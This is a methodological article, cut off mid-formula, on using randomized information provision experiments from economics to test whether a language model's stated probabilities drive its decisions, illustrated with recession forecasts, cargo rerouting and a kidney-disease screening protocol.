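# Randomized information provision as a test of whether a language model's beliefs drive its actions

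## What the test asks and where it comes from

In an information provision experiment, researchers give a fact to randomly chosen people, then measure what those people believe and do. Economists use these experiments to test whether a belief causes a behaviour, such as whether households spend less because they expect a recession. Researchers can apply the same design to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and software agents. They put a fact into the text the model receives, ask it for a probability, and give it a decision to make. If the probability drives the decision, the two should move in the same direction and by consistent amounts.

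Agreement between a model's words and actions does not show that its beliefs drive its actions. Suppose a company uses a model to plan its shipments. When an employee asks how likely a port is to close next week, the model answers 70 percent. When the employee hands it the decision, it pays extra to send the cargo through another port. But the prompt (the text the model received) may describe a dock strike in an alarmed tone, and that tone may separately produce both the high estimate and the cautious decision. If so, correcting the estimate would not change the shipments.

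Economists face the same difficulty when they study people. Fuster and Zafar (2022), in *Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations*, illustrate it with the choice of a college major. Students who expect a subject to pay well choose it more often, but a student who likes the subject may both choose it and expect it to pay well. Comparing students isolates the effect of expected earnings only if tastes are unrelated to beliefs about earnings, which Fuster and Zafar think unlikely. Following the same students for several years does not fully solve the problem, because their tastes can also change. An experiment inside a survey changes the belief within minutes, while tastes stay the same.

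One of the most influential early examples is a 2010 study by the economist Robert Jensen of eighth-graders in the Dominican Republic, who underestimated how much secondary schooling raises earnings. Jensen collected earnings data himself, because no public figures existed, and gave the averages to a randomly chosen group of the students. Four to six months later, that group still gave higher estimates of the returns to schooling than the others did, and they went on to complete more schooling. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) review applications to inflation, house prices, tax payment, voting, vaccination and other topics, and report a strong rise over ten years in the number of such studies in leading economics journals. They also note that most of the studies in developing countries measure behaviour but not beliefs, which makes it hard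 to say why one information campaign worked and another failed.

### The four steps in a human experiment

In the full design, random assignment determines which signal a person receives, the signal shifts a belief, and the belief shifts an action. The signal is a piece of information, usually a number such as a forecast. Roth and Wohlfart (2019), in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, used this design with 1,124 full-time workers in the United States in the summer of 2017.

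Each respondent first estimated the probability that US economic output would fall in the last quarter of the year. This estimate was their prior, the belief they held before receiving the information. The average answer was 41 percent, while the median among professional forecasters was 15 percent.

Next, a computer randomly assigned 555 respondents to see a forecast of 5 percent and 569 to see a forecast of 35 percent. Both were real forecasts from members of a panel that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys every quarter. One forecaster was among the most optimistic on the panel, and the other was the most pessimistic. A chart showed each respondent the forecast beside their own estimate.

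The respondents then answered questions about unemployment, their own finances and their spending plans. They gave their posterior, the belief they held after receiving the information, at the end of the survey, roughly ten minutes after the forecast. Roth and Wohlfart added this delay to make people less likely to repeat a number they had just seen. Two weeks later they interviewed 737 of the respondents again, gave them no new information, and asked what they had bought in the meantime.

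The forecasts moved beliefs. The average posterior was 34.3 percent among people who saw the pessimistic forecast and 24.3 percent among those who saw the optimistic one, so signals 30 points apart left beliefs 10 points apart. Economists express this as a learning rate, the fraction of the gap between prior and signal that the updated belief closes:

learning rate = (posterior − prior) / (signal − prior)

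A person who starts at 40 percent, sees a forecast of 5 percent and ends at 29 percent has moved 11 of the 35 points toward the forecast, a learning rate of 0.31. Roth and Wohlfart estimate a rate of 0.318 for their sample.

Actions also changed, though the evidence is thinner. A 10-point rise in the perceived probability of a recession lowered planned growth in everyday spending by 13 percent of a standard deviation and the probability of buying stocks by 5 percentage points. The belief effect is the change in choice caused by a one-unit change in belief. For stock buying, it is a drop of half a percentage point for each one-point rise in perceived recession probability. The stock result comes from the self-reports of 95 buyers, 54 in the optimistic group and 41 in the pessimistic one. Roth and Wohlfart found no significant effect on actual everyday spending or purchases of durable goods.

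### Why the comparison group matters

Researchers can compare the people who received a signal with a passive control group, which receives no information, or an active control group, which receives a different signal on the same subject. The recession study uses an active control group, comparing people who received one forecast with people who received the other.

The study's figures show that a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the forecasts' effect. People who saw the 35 percent forecast went from an average of 41.8 percent to 34.3 percent, slightly below the forecast. People who saw the 5 percent forecast went from 40.2 to 24.3 percent. A learning rate of 0.318 accounts for about 2 points of the first fall and 11 points of the second. The remaining fall is about 5 points in both groups, so the difference between the forecasts cannot explain it. Some people may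 have thought harder when they answered the question a second time. Comparing the two groups cancels out this shared fall.

Roth and Wohlfart preferred an active control for two reasons. First, with a passive control, the information creates a difference in beliefs only among people whose priors were far from the signal, so the result describes badly informed people. Second, receiving any forecast, whether high or low, can draw attention to recessions and make people more certain of their estimates. With an active control, both groups receive a forecast, so they should share these side effects.

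An active control also has drawbacks. It leaves no untouched baseline, so researchers cannot tell how far the survey itself changed people's minds. Haaland and colleagues add that sometimes only one true figure exists, so giving the control group a different one would mean deceiving people. A passive control is also the natural choice for testing whether publishing a fact changes anything.

Neither kind of control group guarantees the assumption on which the whole interpretation rests. Economists call it the exclusion restriction: the information affects the action only by changing the belief. Vilfort and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, write it as

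Y<sub>i</sub><sup>g</sup>(B) = Y<sub>i</sub>(B)

In words, a person *i* who holds belief *B* takes the same action *Y* whichever group *g* they were in. Randomization ensures that the groups are alike beforehand, but a gloomy forecast could still frighten people into saving before they revise any probability. Information can also shift several beliefs at once. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which news about inflation changed people's expectations of economic growth, so a change in behaviour after such news could come from either belief.

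Researchers can check some of these alternative routes. In a separate online experiment, Roth and Wohlfart replaced the forecast with an irrelevant statistic (5 percent of the US population in 1970 were legal immigrants), and recession estimates did not change. In another, telling participants that the researchers expected optimistic answers hardly changed the answers. In the main study, the two forecast groups still differed by 4 points after two weeks, longer than the effect should last if participants were only repeating the number. These checks make it more credible that the forecasts changed beliefs. They provide less evidence about whether the forecasts affected spending and stock purchases only through those beliefs.

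### The same chain in a language model

For a model, the information treatment is a fact that researchers add to the prompt in a randomly chosen subset of runs to shift a belief. Each run starts the task afresh. The stated belief is the probability or estimate the model gives when asked about a fact. Using this term does not imply that the model has inner experience. The choice is what the model does in a decision task, such as betting, ordering a test or calling a software tool. Researchers measure it as the share of repeated runs in which the model takes each option.

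The counterpart of the individual person is less obvious. In an essay on "LLM psychology", Wilder asks whether the holder of a belief is the model alone, the model with its standing instructions, or the model with a whole conversation. The unit here is the instance, which means one model plus the text in its context window (the text it can draw on when it responds). Changing the forecast in the prompt therefore creates a different instance of the same model.

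The port example, with invented numbers, shows how the terms fit together.

| Term | In the port example |
|---|---|
| Stated belief | Without a forecast, the model puts the chance of closure at 30 percent |
| Choice | Without a forecast, it reroutes the cargo in 20 of 100 runs |
| Information treatment | A forecast from the port authority, added to randomly chosen runs |
| Signal | A 60 percent chance of closure |
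| Passive control | Runs with no forecast |
| Active control | Runs with a forecast of 10 percent |
| Placebo text | A notice of the same length and format from the same authority, about a subject with no bearing on closure |
| Learning rate | The stated belief rises from 30 to 45 percent, half the distance to 60, so the rate is 0.5 |
| Belief effect | Rerouting rises from 20 to 35 runs in 100, or one percentage point per point of belief |
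| Choice curve | The share of runs that reroute, plotted against the stated belief |
| Exclusion restriction | The forecast affects rerouting only by changing the belief about closure |
| Instance | The model together with one version of the prompt |

When a model's stated beliefs match its actions, something already in the prompt may have produced both. Random assignment rules out that explanation, but the text of the forecast could still raise the stated probability and the share of rerouted shipments through separate processes. The size of each change therefore matters as well as its direction. Suppose several quite different facts each move the stated belief from 30 to 45 percent and rerouting from 20 to 35 runs in 100. A single belief would then be a good explanation for both changes. If an alarming sentence increases rerouting but leaves the stated belief at 30 percent, the sentence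 is affecting the choice directly.

Researchers have carried out many parts of this design on models, but no study yet appears to have applied the complete procedure to a model's own decisions.

### What "belief" means for a model

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs at all. On the interpretationist view, which Wilder traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has the beliefs that best predict its actions, assuming it behaves at least somewhat rationally given its purposes and information. Attributing beliefs to a system is useful only if it behaves coherently across situations, so that its response in one helps predict its response in another.

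The assumption of rationality is needed because any act fits some combination of beliefs and goals. A model that reroutes cargo may expect the port to close, or it may expect the port to stay open and have the goal of wasting money. Only a standard of sensible behaviour rules out the second reading. Wilder points to a precise version of this standard in decision theory, a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. An agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, which can be called its beliefs.

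The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also examine internal representations, along with dispositions to act, in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several of the main philosophical theories of representation.

Sceptics reply that all this reads too much into text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the view that models are cultural technologies, like photocopiers or printing presses. A press that prints "the port will close" expects nothing about the port. On this view, even a new sentence may take its meaning from the human writing behind it. Lederman and Mahowald defend the view up to a point, but argue that it has trouble with cases in which a model coins a new name for a new thing. In a passage quoted by the computing magazine ACM Queue, "Stochastic Parrots",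 a well-known critique of language models, similarly warns that people tend to find meaning in synthetic text where there is none.

Researchers can run the experiment without deciding whether the model has beliefs. It requires a probability that the model states, a choice it makes, and a randomly assigned fact, and a sceptic can treat all three as text. If choices follow stated probabilities across many kinds of information, an interpretationist has grounds for saying that the model acts on a belief, while a sceptic would describe this as a regularity in its output. If choices do not follow stated probabilities, an interpretationist should conclude that the model's beliefs differ from its statements or that it has none on the subject. Under either description, people who rely on the model learn whether its stated probabilities are a guide to what it will do when the facts change.

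### In people, too, beliefs often move without attitudes

People do not act on every belief, so a model should not be judged against an imagined person who does. According to Haaland and colleagues, information typically has much smaller effects on attitudes and behaviour than on beliefs. In one experiment they review, information about social mobility raised the perceived chance of remaining in the poorest fifth of the population by 9.7 percentage points but had essentially no average effect on policy preferences. Another experiment they review is an exception. Research evidence on the labour-market effects of low-skilled immigration made people more optimistic about those effects by 17.1 percent of a standard deviation and more favourable to such immigration by 14.1 percent of a standard deviation.

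The largest body of evidence concerns inequality and redistribution. Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, reviewed 59 studies containing 119 information treatments. Only 32 treatments included a direct check of whether people's beliefs about the relevant fact became more accurate, and in 31 of them they did. The effects on policy views were much less consistent. Of 185 estimates of the effect on support for redistribution, 63 percent were not statistically significant, and the rest included both increases and decreases.

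That 63 percent needs careful interpretation, because an insignificant result can hide a small effect. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 respondents per group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 15 percent of a standard deviation. Pooling data across studies makes small effects easier to detect. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* (Ciani and colleagues, 2021) combined 84 treatments from 36 studies. According to Marino and colleagues' summary, it found a sizeable effect on perceptions and concerns about inequality but a rather small one on demand for redistribution, so the effect on demand is better described as weak than absent.

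The direction of people's errors does not seem to explain why correcting them has weak effects. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *What do people value in equality?*, consider it well established that people underestimate income inequality, and report that correcting this belief has limited effects. Henkel, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about Inequality and the Nature of Support for Redistribution*, found that a representative Swiss sample vastly overestimated inequality. At the time of a real vote on a highly redistributive proposal, their information corrected this error among both selfish and altruistic people, but overall support for redistribution was essentially unchanged.

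A German experiment found almost exactly the pattern that the test on models is meant to detect, in which a belief correlates with an attitude but changing the belief does not change the attitude. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 3,000 people. Respondents who doubted that information campaigns change minds were also less keen on spreading such information. The researchers then told a random group about the 63 percent figure from the Marino review. The share who thought that campaigns mostly have no effect on support for redistribution rose from 46 to 63 percent. Support for spreading the information did not change on any of five measures, which included real donations and newsletter subscriptions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of meaningful size.

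These respondents were not necessarily being inconsistent. Economists usually explain a choice by preferences and constraints as well as beliefs, and a belief can change without affecting the reason for an attitude. When Blesse and colleagues asked why an informed public matters, about 40 percent of respondents described information as essential to democratic government, participation and forming opinions. That reason holds whether or not campaigns change anyone's view of redistribution. The same may be true of a model. If its instructions say to reroute every shipment during a strike, a new forecast should not change its choice. A weak effect of beliefs on choices counts against a model only where the better option depends on the probability, as it does in a bet. Even there, the fair comparison is with people doing the same task.

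## Choosing the belief, the choice and the information

To run the test on a model, researchers need to choose a belief, a way to ask about it, a decision that depends on it and a fact that might change it. These choices constrain each other. A fact that moves a belief from 40 to 60 percent is useless if the sensible decision is the same at both values. The main example here is the decision whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. It comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which used it to study how well a model's answers to one question predict its answers to others.

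### A belief that can move

The model should be unsure about the fact in question. If it already puts the probability at 99 percent, supporting evidence can hardly raise it. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, ran into this problem when they asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what share of nurses perform surgery. The models answered exactly zero in at least 99 percent of trials, which left almost no variation to analyse.

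The belief should also be one that new information can change. The capital of France appears so often in training text that a model will probably treat a contrary sentence in the prompt as a mistake or a game. Facts about one patient or one shipment are better, because training cannot have settled them. Besides kidney disease, Smolin and Wilder asked about the hidden roles of players in the party game Werewolf and about the results of social science experiments. Each question had a yes-or-no answer that was available to the researchers but not to the model. Haaland and colleagues recommend beliefs with an objective benchmark of this kind, partly because respondents are then less likely to interpret the question in different ways.

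### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder tested how informative that answer is by asking nine models 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a likelihood, but most asked for a decision. They used the answers to estimate a single underlying degree of belief. For the best models, one stated probability retained over 90 percent of the predictive power of the full set of answers, but it retained much less for weak models.

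Stated probabilities vary from run to run, so Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, averaged five independent answers per case. Stated probabilities also cluster near 0 and 100 percent. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tried to reduce this clustering by asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. The share of answers within 5 points of either end of the scale fell in all 15 model configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. The method can also make beliefs look less responsive to new information. In the worst case, the averaged answers moved 13.7 points less than single estimates did.

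A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can ask the model whether the patient has kidney disease, allow only "yes" or "no", and read the probability of "yes". *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual adjustment, which divides the probability of one answer by the total for all permitted answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the adjusted probability of "yes" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75.

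That figure is the chance that the model will answer "yes", which may differ from the probability it assigns to the disease. A model that considers the disease 70 percent likely could reasonably answer "yes" every time. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated certainty about its answers had an average correlation of only 0.42 with its token probabilities, the highest of the six models they tested. With newer models, *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports broadly similar patterns under both methods, though token probabilities were noisier and somewhat offset. Token probabilities can also be unavailable, since most companies that sell access to models reveal them for only the few most likely tokens, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026).

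Asking the yes-or-no question many times and counting the answers has the same ambiguity. A model that believes something is 70 percent likely can answer "yes" in every one of 100 runs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* repeatedly asked Llama-3.3-70B to name one travel destination, and the answers were concentrated on very few places. When asked once for a full distribution, the model gave a much more varied one. Counting answers is the right way to measure a choice, but a stated probability averaged over several runs is a better default for measuring a belief. A second question with verbal options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", can serve as a check, since a model cannot answer it by repeating a number from the prompt.

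### Why rewards for accuracy do not solve the problem

Economists sometimes pay people for accurate probabilities through a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which an honest report has the highest expected value. One such rule pays 1 − (q − x)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to receive

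1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q). The expected payment therefore rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards, so the best report is the true belief.

The derivation assumes the person wants as much money as possible on average. A risk-averse person may do better with a different report. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how to correct for this by adjusting the payments using the person's utility function (a measure of how much each amount is worth to them), but researchers must know that function. Haaland and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the prize is fixed and the chance of winning depends on accuracy. This works whatever the person's attitude to risk, as long as they want the prize.

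Researchers do not know what a model wants, if anything. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is hard to justify any specific assumption about a model's utility or to make a promised reward credible in a simulation. Developers could reward accurate reports during training, but training would change the model under study. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also distinguishes incentive design, which takes an agent's utility as fixed, from training, which shapes it.

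A scoring rule can serve as a consistency check. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for probabilities with and without telling them that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the statement changed answers about as much as repeating the question did. For the smaller Llama 4 Scout, it changed them considerably more, which is a reason to be wary of that model's stated probabilities. Stable answers do not prove that a model is reporting its beliefs honestly.

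### A choice that depends on the probability

If researchers ask a model only whether to screen a patient, almost any answer is defensible. The model may recommend screening at a 5 percent risk because it weighs a missed disease heavily. If researchers also state the payoffs, far fewer answers are defensible, because the probability then determines which option is better.

Consider a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Declining it pays nothing. With probability p of disease, the expected gain is

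p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1

This is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, the threshold is about 33.3 percent. Smolin and Wilder also used gains of 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

The same threshold applies to a screening decision in which missing a case is r times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If an unnecessary screening counts as a loss of 1, screening has an expected loss of 1 − p and not screening has an expected loss of p × r. The two are equal at p = 1/(r + 1). A model that minimizes expected loss should therefore decide the same way under either description. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher belief to act when the choice was a bet, while the strongest models showed little of this effect. Risk aversion could explain the difference, so the screening version is the safer default and the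 bet is a useful variation.

Researchers could also write the threshold into the prompt, telling the model to screen whenever the probability is at least 33.3 percent. This makes the task easier, but the test is partly meant to find out whether the model bases its decision on a probability without being told to. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues gave only costs or payoffs, not the threshold.

The threshold should lie between the model's likely beliefs before and after it receives the information. Suppose a signal raises the belief from 40 to 60 percent. If missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary screening, a consistent model screens both before and after the signal, so the data show no effect of belief on choice. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the same signal should reverse the decision. Testing the same cases with several relative weights for the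 two errors shows more of the choice curve.

When token probabilities are available, researchers can measure the choice with fewer runs. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, locate the first token that settles the choice and record the probability of each option at that point. They call the result "model belief", but it measures how likely the model is to choose something, such as a brand of nappies, not how likely the model considers a fact.

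Sun and Zhang prove that the average of these probabilities equals the long-run share of choices and varies less from run to run. It varies less because each choice is recorded as only 0 or 1, while the probability behind it might be 0.6. In their experiment, GPT-4o chose between Pampers, Huggies and neither at 16 different prices for Pampers, with 1,000 runs at each price. Using the probabilities cut the computation needed for accurate estimates of price sensitivity by a factor of up to 20. With the newer GPT-5.2, using them required about one sixth as many runs.

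The method requires the model to sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as it does at temperature 1 with no further filtering. It is less useful when the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning may push the probability of the deciding token close to 0 or 1. The probability then provides little more information than the choice itself.

### Asking for both without mixing them

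If a model states a probability and then makes a decision in the same conversation, the probability becomes part of the prompt for the decision, and the model may act in line with it just to stay consistent. If the decision comes first, the model may pick a probability that justifies it. Experiments on people have the same problem, and payment can make it worse. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) explains that a badly designed reward can lead someone to choose an option they know to be poor so that they can collect a larger payment for correctly reporting low confidence in it.

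Vitali and Banaji's experiment shows how much earlier questions can affect later answers. They asked each model about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and one a nurse, and revealed that one of them had performed surgery. When questions about how often doctors and nurses perform surgery came first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a final probability of 100 percent in all 210 sessions. When those questions came last, its median answer was 95 percent. Order also affected GPT-4o's answers and, less strongly, people's.

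Yamin, Tang and colleagues avoid such contamination by asking for the belief and the decision in separate context windows. This works well when the model answers without reasoning first. If it does reason first, each window will contain different reasoning, so the belief stated in one may not be the belief the model held when it made the decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs do differ between lines of reasoning about the same case.

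A better design copies one context and asks a different question in each copy:

1. Give the model the case, the payoffs and the information treatment.
2. Ask it to discuss the evidence, without giving a number or making a decision.
3. Save the whole text, including the model's discussion, and make two copies.
4. Ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other, with a short answer in both.

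The copies are identical up to the final question, and neither answer can influence the other. Smolin and Wilder used this approach with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and replayed each one exactly before asking for probabilities and decisions. The final answers should be short because further reasoning would let the copies diverge again.

Asking the model to discuss the evidence may make it rely on its beliefs more than it normally would, so some runs should ask only for the decision. Some commercial services hide a model's full reasoning, so researchers can copy only the visible text and have to compare averages over many runs instead of matched pairs.

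Adding payoffs to a prompt can change a model's stated beliefs even when the evidence about the case stays the same. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found changes of 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise when six small models answered without reasoning. The payoffs should therefore appear in both copies and stay the same whatever signal the model receives. A separate set of runs without payoffs can show whether the stakes are distorting the belief.

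### Designing the signal and the placebo

The main result should come from comparing a high signal with a low one, for the reasons that led Roth and Wohlfart to use two forecasts. Runs without a signal are still worth including because they supply the prior belief. Many human experiments ask each person the same question twice, which these runs make unnecessary for a model. Haaland and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the numbers, since a signal close to the prior will not move it but an extreme one may not be credible.

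Placebo text measures the effect of adding a sentence with no relevant evidence to the prompt. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues used similar text for a different purpose, to test whether models notice missing information. They replaced one of the costs with a sentence of similar length about an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes an intervention takes. In an information experiment, the placebo should also contain the same number as the signal. If the model raises its estimate of disease risk after reading that number in a survey about appointment times, it may be responding to the number alone.

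Signals can be true or invented. Using two real forecasts that disagree, as in the recession study, avoids falsehood but limits researchers to published forecasts. With invented facts, researchers can set the number freely and create cases that the model cannot have seen in training, but the model may draw wider conclusions from an odd fact. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too. Adding those prices to the prompt would hold them fixed but also draw unusual attention to them.

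Gui and Toubia, who ran the pricing experiment, recommend in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) that the prompt state which feature the researchers randomized and the distribution they drew it from. This suits a simulation of consumers better than a test of a model's own decisions, because it reveals to the model that the decision is part of an experiment. Giving the number an ordinary source, such as a random sample of a clinic's patients, should also limit unintended inferences.

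The source affects how far a model updates. Jhang gave models the same new fact either as something else they had learned or as something that someone had said. Attributing the fact to someone made it move beliefs less in 13 of 15 configurations. The difference was 2.0 to 8.9 points, compared with a total movement of 16.1 to 28.9 points when the fact was given without attribution. A vague source therefore weakens the treatment. With a very authoritative source, such as a health ministry, a model may defer to the source's apparent wishes without revising its estimate of the risk. A named but unremarkable source, such as the clinic's own records, is a reasonable compromise.

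A fact can also reach the model by several routes. In a user's message, it may look like a hint about the answer the user wants. In a retrieved document, it comes with a title, a date and perhaps other material, and as the output of a software tool it looks like a measurement. Researchers should use the route that matches the model's intended job and keep it the same for high, low and placebo text, because packaging alone can change choices. (Developers can also put a fact into a model by training, which requires a different design.)

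The signal must not change the payoffs or recommend an action. "Half of similar patients have the disease" is suitable. "Clinics that miss the disease face lawsuits" is not, because it raises the penalty for a missed diagnosis, and neither is "guidelines favour screening patients like this one", because it recommends an action. A signal needs rewriting if it would give someone who already knows the exact probability of disease a reason to change the decision.

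### What to randomize when every case can be in every group

A person who has seen the high forecast cannot go back and see only the low one, so Roth and Wohlfart had to compare different people. With a model, researchers can run the same patient under the high signal, the low signal, the placebo and no signal, and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

Running each patient with both signals makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a model screens one patient in 90 percent of runs and another in 10 percent before it sees any signal. If the first patient appeared only with the high signal and the second only with the low one, most of the difference in screening would come from the patients. When both patients appear with both signals, that difference no longer affects the comparison, and researchers can measure the change in belief and choice for each patient separately.

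Other features of the experiment can still bias the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese subjects and English prompts for American ones, so language alone could explain any difference between them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the high signal is worded more urgently than the low one. Researchers should write several versions of the sentence, each with identical wording for the high and low signals except for the number, and choose a version at random for each set of runs. They should also randomize the order of the answer options and the position of the sentence in the prompt. The order of the runs should be random too, in case a company updates its model partway through.

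The cases should be drawn at random from the kind of decision the study is about. Ten thousand runs of one prompt give a very precise estimate for that prompt but little evidence about any other. Once each case has a reasonable number of runs, adding more cases and wordings is more useful than adding more runs.

### A sample protocol for a screening decision

The following protocol adapts Smolin and Wilder's kidney disease task. Its signals, placebo and number of runs are proposals that no published study has tested in this form.

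| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Case | A patient profile with age, sex, body mass index, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease |
| Payoffs | "Failing to screen a patient who has chronic kidney disease costs twice as much as screening a patient who does not." |
| High signal | "The clinic tested 40 randomly chosen patients of similar age. It found chronic kidney disease in 20 of them." |
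| Low signal | The same text, with 4 in place of 20 |
| Placebo text | "The clinic surveyed 40 randomly chosen patients of similar age. It found a preference for morning appointments in 20 of them." Half the runs use 4 in place of 20 |
| Passive control | No added text |
| Request for discussion | "Discuss the evidence on whether this patient has chronic kidney disease. Do not give a number or recommend a decision." |
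| Belief question | "What is the probability that this patient has chronic kidney disease? Reply only with a number between 0 and 1." |
| Choice question | "Do you recommend screening this patient? Reply only with A or B." The two options follow |

The signals are counts out of 40 so that copying is easy to spot. If the signal is 20 out of 40, a model that copies the number will report 20 percent, while one that uses the evidence will move towards 50 percent.

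1. Choose the cases. Ask the belief question five times for several hundred profiles, with no added text, and keep 100 whose average answer is between 15 and 50 percent. Do not reuse these answers in the analysis. Some profiles will have qualified because of a chance high or low answer, and their beliefs would seem to shift when the model answered again.

2. Write five wordings of the signal and a matching placebo for each. Remove any wording that mentions consequences, expresses alarm or hints at a decision. Fix the wordings, the number of runs and the planned comparisons before collecting the main data.

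3. Generate the discussions. For each patient, run the high signal, low signal, placebo and passive control 20 times each at a temperature of 1, which produces 8,000 discussions. Draw the wording and its position at random, and use the same draw for the high, low and placebo versions.

4. Copy each discussion. Ask the belief question in one copy and the choice question in the other, with the order of the two options randomized. This gives 16,000 short answers.

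5. Handle failures in the same way throughout. If an answer is unusable, ask once more and then record it as missing. Report missing answers separately for each version of the prompt, since a model that refuses more often after a high signal would distort the comparison.

6. For each patient and each version, calculate the average stated belief and the share of runs that recommend screening. With 20 runs, the share for one patient has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Averaging over 100 patients reduces the error from run-to-run variation to about 1.1 points, or 1.6 points for the difference between two versions. Patients also differ in how they respond to the signal, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole patients with all their runs.

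7. Repeat the experiment with a missed case costing four times as much as an unnecessary screening, which lowers the threshold from 33.3 to 20 percent. Add a smaller set of runs that asks for the belief with no costs in the prompt, and another that asks for the decision without a discussion.

Suppose the average belief for a patient is 25 percent with no added text, 15 percent after the low signal and 40 percent after the high one. At the 33.3 percent threshold, a model that acts on its stated beliefs should usually recommend screening only after the high signal. At the 20 percent threshold, it should usually recommend screening both with no added text and after the high signal, but not after the low one. The placebo should have little effect on either the belief or the decision.

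## Checking whether stated beliefs and choices agree before treatment

In the kidney disease protocol, the runs with no added text also provide a first check on whether the model's recommendations match its stated beliefs. The model will state a risk near 15 percent for some of the 100 patients and near 50 percent for others. If it acts on these beliefs, it should recommend screening more often for the patients it rates as higher risk. If it doesn't, a later change in both stated risks and recommendations after a signal will be hard to interpret, and researchers will have found this out with a quarter as many runs as the main experiment requires. The same runs also give a first estimate of the choice curve, which helps predict how much a given change in belief should change the choice.

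The check is correlational, so passing it does not show that beliefs drive choices, as in the port example. A model might recommend screening for every diabetic over 60 and also state higher risks for older patients and for diabetics. A survey result from the clinic could then raise the risks it states without changing any of its recommendations. Failing the check does not rule out a connection either, since a poor measure of belief can hide one.

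### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate context windows. They derived two conditions that stated beliefs should meet if those beliefs guide choices. Researchers can check both conditions without knowing what the model prefers.

The first is sufficiency. Among cases with the same stated belief, the choice should carry no further information about the outcome:

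Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

Here *a* is the action, *p* is the stated probability of disease, and θ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might state a 30 percent risk for each of 100 patients, but diagnose the disease in 40 and rule it out in 60. If the stated risk summarizes all the model's information about whether a patient has the disease, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 24 of the 40 have it but only 6 of the 60 do, the model has distinguished between patients to whom it assigned the same risk.

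The condition follows from a broad model of near-rational choice, in which the agent tends to pick actions with higher expected utility but may also choose partly at random or lean towards a default. Facts about the patient affect its choice only through its belief about the disease. Once that belief is fixed, any remaining variation in its choices is random and cannot predict who is ill. Yamin and colleagues show that the condition also holds for agents who are averse to risk or losses, so caution alone cannot explain a violation.

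The derivation assumes that the agent cares only about its action and the outcome. A model that habitually diagnosed older patients, whatever their risk, would violate sufficiency if age also predicted the disease. Yamin and colleagues count such a habit as part of the model's belief, because no one could distinguish the two by observing its choices. If preferences could depend on every detail of the case, any behaviour would count as rational.

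A model that states random probabilities and makes random choices would satisfy sufficiency, so a further condition is necessary. Monotonicity means that choices shift steadily with belief. With two options, the share of diagnoses must not fall as the stated risk rises. Yamin and colleagues also let models defer the decision, which makes the condition slightly more complicated. Let *d<sub>a</sub>* be how much better action *a* is when the patient has the disease than when the patient does not, and let *q<sub>a</sub>(p)* be the share of cases with stated risk *p* in which the model takes that action. The sum

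Σ<sub>a</sub> q<sub>a</sub>(p) d<sub>a</sub>

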